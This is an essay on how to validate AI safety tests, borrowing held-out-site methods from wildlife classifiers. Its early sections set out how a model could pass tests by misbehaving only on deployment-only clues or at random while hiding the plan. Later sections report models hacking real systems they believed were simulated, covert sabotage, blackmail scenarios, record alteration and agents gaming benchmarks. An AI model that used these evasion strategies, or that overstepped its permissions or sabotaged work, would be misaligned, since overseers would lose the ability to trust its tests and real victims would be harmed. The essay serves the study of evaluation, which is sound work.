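P(real | clue) = P(clue | real) P(real) ÷ [P(clue | real) P(real) + P(clue | test) P(test)]

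If a clue never occurs in tests, a model that sees it can be certain that the situation is real. In the essay's example, such a clue appears in 1% of high-stakes deployments. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the clue will pass every test, even if the tests are made to look more like ordinary use.

The essay also describes a strategy that a model could use to pass tests even if they look identical to deployment. A model that misbehaves at random once in 10,000 interactions has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of getting through 1,000 tests without misbehaving. In deployment, at a million interactions a day, it would misbehave about 100 times daily. The model would need a source of randomness and a way to keep the plan out of its visible reasoning.

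A model that recognises a test poses a different problem from a wildlife classifier that fails at a new site. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates fragility, where a model's behaviour depends on accidental features of a test, from strategic dependence, where it pursues different aims in different settings. A classifier that relies on the scenery is fragile, and tests at more sites will tend to expose this reliance. A strategic model could behave well in each additional test, and the paper argues that no finite set of tests can identify what such a model would do elsewhere.

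One reply is that the strategy takes planning, which monitors might detect in the model's reasoning or activations. The essay accepts this as a real defence but warns that training against visible scheming could favour models that scheme without visible signs.

*Bounding eval awareness* proposes asking trusted people to explore some environments with real access to the internet and computing equipment and others that imitate it, and to judge which are real. Developers could then train a classifier on records of these sessions, in case a model can pick up patterns that people miss. If neither the people nor the classifier can tell the environments apart, a model of roughly human ability probably couldn't either. The proposal is expensive, and the paper says that it would not rule out scheming. A commenter objects that a model could wait for the most convincing situation among a billion, and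 that developers couldn't afford enough tests to match it.

Another critic, replying to the essay, thinks that measuring awareness could create false confidence. A model might act on a narrower question than whether it is deployed, such as whether it could get away with something in this one place. It could then do badly on every measure of recognising deployment and still be dangerous.

The argument concerns models that conceal their aims, but staged audits can catch some models that don't conceal them. At Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company without teaching them to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. This is good evidence that such an audit can detect open sabotage, although the study covered few cases and did not test whether an audit can detect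 concealed sabotage.

### Models that were told they were in a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, so the tests had real victims. Believing that nothing was real did not prevent the harm and may have made it easier to justify.

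Anthropic first suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later judged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote, so its researchers edited the incident records and had the models continue from there. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

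Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It acted against the target in about 69% of continuations from the unedited record, and in 67% when evidence that the company was real was added. The rate fell to 23% with a notice that access was forbidden, and most of those cases were harmless reading. It fell to zero with an explicit instruction from the user. A more realistic test would probably not have changed this model's behaviour, because its mistake was about permission.

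Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated a risk of misconduct this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within its permitted limits. The company has since added one. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using the 30% to predict what they would do on a real network.

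## What ecological validation can and cannot do for AI safety tests

None of Anthropic's pre-release tests resembled the hacking exercises in which its models misbehaved. Ecologists face a similar gap when classifiers have been tested only at familiar sites. Testers have to decide what counts as a site for a system with no fixed location before they can use ecologists' remedies.

### What counts as a site for an AI model

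Pictures from one camera share scenery, equipment and a mix of animals, so a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes on them. For an AI model, the equivalent of a camera site is a group of conversations or tasks that are likely to share failures because they share circumstances, such as a kind of scenario, a set of tools and instructions, a user population or a time period.

A scenario family is a set of prompts that share one basic situation, such as a model learning that an engineer plans to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three such situations, including one that tempts it to blackmail someone. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also showed careful ethical reasoning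 lowered the rate to about 3%. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people after training of this kind, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Tools and instructions can matter as much as the scenario. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-4.1 that earlier training had made broadly misaligned. After further training on 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless examples, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but it still gave many when its instructions set it up for coding. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar gap in their own company's training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models used chats without tools, and it proved insufficient once the models had tools.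 Adding tool descriptions to those training chats substantially reduced misconduct, even though the tools were of no use for the users' requests.

The OpenAI replays provide evidence about differences between users and between time periods. Forecasts based on chats that people had shared publicly were less accurate, and misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week than from model to model.

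These kinds of site overlap, and a tester has to choose which to hold out. The elk study suggests holding out larger and larger groups until the score stops falling. A tester could try new wordings of a familiar scenario, then new scenarios, then new scenarios with new tools. If misconduct jumps only at the last step, tools are the level to hold out. The sabotage tests that Souly and colleagues built from four factors would suit this comparison. Two of their scenarios that differ only in whether a user is present may well share failures, so counting them as one family is safer until the results show otherwise.

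### Why a test of the model alone cannot settle the matter

At the University of Oxford, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express deployed behavior, *B*, as a function of three things:

B = f(M, S, C)

*M* is the trained model. *S* is the software around it, including its instructions, memory, search and tools. *C* is the context, meaning the users, their tasks and whoever oversees the work.

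Suppose two clinics use the same model. One returns the model's first answer to every question, including questions about drug interactions. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current drugs and allergies before it recommends anything. No test of the model alone can show which clinic's system is safer, because the model is the same in both.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran a small experiment with three models, four sets of instructions and 15 prompts, which gave 180 transcripts. Two raters, who didn't know which instructions the model had received, scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check it. The table shows the averages for the 12 prompts that left out information the model needed.

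| Model | Plain instructions | Instructions to state confidence, assumptions and ways to check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The same instructions gave one model a perfect score, left another unchanged and seem to have made the third worse. A developer therefore can't assume that instructions will affect one model the way they affected another. Each average comes from 12 prompts, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, and the experiment measured help with checking answers, not misconduct.

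The argument is sound, but a test that cannot identify deployed behavior can still provide information about it, as a held-out-site score does for a new camera. Developers can also test the model together with the software they ship, which leaves only the context unknown. But when a company sells access to a bare model, its customers also choose the software, *S*.

### From field practice to test procedure

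| For a wildlife classifier | For an AI model |
|---|---|
| Hold out whole sites | Keep whole scenario families out of training and tuning |
| Report the spread between sites | Publish a result for each family, and base the margin of error on families |
| State where a score applies | Name the model version, instructions, tools, users and dates |
| Mark places unlike the training data | Flag real uses that resemble no tested family |
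| Label a local sample | Have people grade a random sample of real conversations |
| Check the classifier again next season | Publish forecasts before release and compare them with real use |

These pairings are an inference from the wildlife cases, but AI researchers have already borrowed one idea directly from ecology. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, applies the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert's warning about pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent.

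Some researchers already hold out whole benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. For each failure, the agents tuned their methods on three to five benchmarks and never saw one that was held out. The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark in all ten cases. Tuning on only one benchmark gave results that did not transfer, which matches what ecologists found when they trained on too few sites. The researchers also used the held-out benchmark to choose which methods to examine further, so they kept a set of simulated conversations for the final test. The 2018 desert study similarly used one camera for validation and nine others for the final test. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the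 agents' 1,601 work records. The cheating included building training data to imitate the benchmark, which is a deliberate kind of leakage.

Reporting the spread is easy but uncommon. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to calculate margins of error for related questions, such as one question translated into many languages. But *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public safety documents from developers and found only one result with the exact numbers of failures and trials, and none with information about how the failures clustered. The one result, from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an old model, was four harmful cases among 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But the testers had collected five responses to each prompt, and the report did not give the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

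In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models 20 times each through a scenario in which an AI company overrules its own model's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did. The published intervals show how much a rate might change with another 20 runs of this scenario, but they don't cover other scenarios, just as more pictures from one camera reveal little about the next camera. Lynch and colleagues had also searched for failures and adjusted the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so they warn against using the rates to rank models.

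Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a six-row form for stating which deployments a result covers. Its last row replaces "model M is aligned" with a score for a particular model, software and context. Williams and colleagues already come close to this for ChatGPT by listing the models and dates behind their forecasts and the kinds of conversation they excluded.

Flagging unfamiliar uses seems to be the least developed of these practices. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.06 to the real queries. A developer could use a measure like this to flag conversations unlike any tested family, as mapmakers use the dissimilarity index. Like the index, it would miss differences in anything it doesn't measure. For example, two requests can have almost the same wording even though one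 goes to a model that can only talk and the other to a model that can delete files. Kaur also points out that the real queries represent ordinary use, and that the test prompts may be much closer to deliberate attacks.

OpenAI grades samples of real conversations and checks its forecasts after release. It announced in June 2026 that it had begun using this method in its safety reviews. People would still need to check a sample of the AI grader's decisions. Other safety tests often aren't checked against real use. For example, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) measures 37 behaviors but leaves to future work whether the scores predict incidents or user complaints.

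In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe how medicine acts on problems found after release. Reports to a US vaccine database helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and the finding led to a warning and a changed dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Weidinger and colleagues want AI developers to use findings from after release to improve the tests they run before it. If monitoring showed that people often misunderstand working code from a model, for example, a coding test could also score how readable the code is.

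### A clean result on 1,000 prompts

Suppose a tester writes ten scenario families with 100 prompts each, and the model misbehaves on none of them. Suppose also that earlier tests suggest a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same family. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) explains that a correlation of this size means differences between groups account for a fifth of the total variation. By the design-effect formula, the 1,000 prompts then carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The tester has to take the correlation from elsewhere, because a run with no failures has no variation to estimate it from.

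How much misbehavior could such a result miss? If a share *p* of all families would show the behavior, the chance that ten random families are all clean is (1 − p)^10. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%

| What the tester counts | Upper limit | What the limit describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, as if independent | 0.3% | Share of prompts on which the model misbehaves |
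| 10 families | 26% | Share of families that show the behavior |

Someone who reads only the first row would think the test had nearly ruled the behavior out. Kaur warns against putting 48 into the same formula, which would give 6%. The exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and 48 is only an approximation for calculating margins of error. A better method uses a statistical model in which each family has its own failure rate.

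The 26% limit also depends on 100 prompts being enough to reveal the behavior in any family that has it. A family in which the model misbehaves on 1% of prompts has a 37% chance of showing no misbehavior in the test. Spreading the 1,000 prompts over 100 families would lower the limit from 26% to 3%, but each family would get only ten prompts, and a family with a 5% failure rate would show no misbehavior about 60% of the time. The better design depends on whether the tester expects frequent misbehavior in a few families or occasional misbehavior in many.

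Now suppose the model misbehaves on 30 prompts, all in one family, for an average rate of 3%. Treating the prompts as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.5 percentage points. Treating the ten families as the units gives 3 points, as large as the rate itself. Even 3 points may be too small, since *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that such calculations need about 50 groups. Publishing the ten separate rates would be more useful than either standard error, because readers would see that nine families had a rate of zero and one had a rate of 30%.

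All of these limits apply to deployment only if the tester drew the families at random from deployment. Ten families that a tester thought up are not a random sample. Kaur makes the general point that, without some assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result places no upper limit on the rate in real use. A developer could get closer to a random sample by grouping randomly sampled real conversations by task and drawing families in proportion to their use. The 26% would then be an upper limit on the share of current use that falls in affected families, but it would not cover uses that begin after the sample was taken.

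### Where the comparison breaks down

A second expert can check whether a picture shows a fox, but a model's intent is harder to establish. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, a founder who is closing a company asks GPT-5.5 to remove a $35,000 payment to himself from a list of assets, calling the entry outdated. The model does so. Anyone can check that it altered the record, but not whether it recognised the fraud. In a neighbouring run, it spotted a problem with the figures and refused to send them to investors. Developers need to know whether it noticed the fraud in the first run, because a model that overlooks harm needs different safeguards from one that notices and continues. The model's written reasoning may not settle the question, since it can misrepresent how the model reached its decision. Grading actions will usually be more reliable than grading motives, but it can't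 distinguish a scheming model from a careless one.

Deployments are also harder to list than cameras. A park can number its cameras and draw some at random, but nobody has a list of all the uses of a general-purpose model, because its developers deliberately leave them open. Weidinger and colleagues compare this with doctors prescribing a drug for conditions outside its approved use, which trials can hardly anticipate. A company can sample recent conversations with a chatbot it runs itself, but not conversations with a model whose weights other people download and run.

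Rare events are a problem in both fields, but an AI failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks may be much more serious than a misidentified deer. At that rate, according to Kaur, 2,100 independent prompts (the size of the largest test set in the comparison) would show no failure 81% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take about 30,000 prompts, compared with 299 for a failure rate of 1%. Deliberate attempts to provoke failures can be far more efficient. Suppose a testing campaign would expose 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flag 10% of acceptable ones. If unsafe models fail once in 1,000 ordinary test prompts and acceptable ones half as often, a campaign that finds no failure is as much evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 of those prompts without a failure. The campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts it uses, because each attempt builds on the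 last.

Measuring the 90% requires a model already known to be unsafe, like the saboteurs Anthropic trained for its audit experiment. If the new model hides its behavior better than those saboteurs did, the figure will be too high. Searching records after the event can also miss incidents. After its hacking incidents, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work because an earlier search had missed a batch containing a fourth incident.

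The most fundamental difference is that a model may respond to the test itself, and its misconduct may increase or decrease as a result. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) followed a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute. In its simulations, most of the models considered in a majority of runs whether the services they reached were simulated.

Adding scenario families does not remove this kind of error. Testing a classifier on held-out cameras works because they are ordinary cameras, in the same kind of place as the cameras it will later be used on. Staged scenarios differ from real use because they are all tests. Even a thousand families would give a precise estimate only of how the model behaves when people test it, which may differ from how it behaves in real use.

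### Whether general-purpose models transfer better

Wildlife classifiers may be a poor guide to large language models because they are so narrow. A network trained on images from ten desert cameras has seen very little, while a large language model has learned from an enormous range of text, so fewer situations should be new to it. The wildlife evidence partly supports this objection, since the performance of MegaDetector and DeepFaune, which had broader training, dropped much less at new sites than the desert classifier's did.

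There is also direct evidence that behavior spreads across topics in a regular way. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to give either unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the models did so in others, such as home repairs. They plotted the rates in the trained field against those in a new one, as Miller and colleagues had done for classifiers. In all 14 main comparisons, a single straight line accounted for at least 90% of the variation across models and training settings. Sycophancy was about as common in new fields as in the trained one, but unsafe advice carried over less strongly.

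Good behavior can also spread beyond the situations used in training. According to *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), narrow training on ethical examples made a model safer even in categories left out of the training. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. This reduced misconduct in tests where Claude itself faced the dilemma and had tools. The reduction was as large as that from training on near-copies of the test, which took a dataset 28 times the size.

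But the pattern is less reliable for a model that was not used to fit the line. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's results from the other four, the predictions typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. In one comparison, one model's unsafe answers spread to the new field much less readily than those of the other four. Training only the last few layers of a network also changed the slope of the line for unsafe advice, so a forecast based on one training method may fail for another. The study covered only fields that involve giving advice and did not vary the tools.

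Other experiments found much less transfer. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training on well-behaved examples caused misbehavior, but mostly on the topic of those examples. The main exception was a small Llama model, whose misbehavior rate on privacy questions reached 31.2% after training on privacy and 13% after training on safety. The GPT-4.1 experiment is a stronger warning, because changing the instructions brought back misalignment that the standard questions no longer detected.

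A general-purpose model's behavior probably transfers better between topics than a narrow classifier's accuracy does between cameras. There is much weaker evidence that it transfers when the tools, instructions or stakes change, and several of the clearest failures occurred after such changes. People also use these models in far more situations than a deer classifier, so a smaller loss in each new situation need not mean fewer failures in total. A tester with a limited budget could reasonably cover fewer topics and more combinations of tools and instructions.
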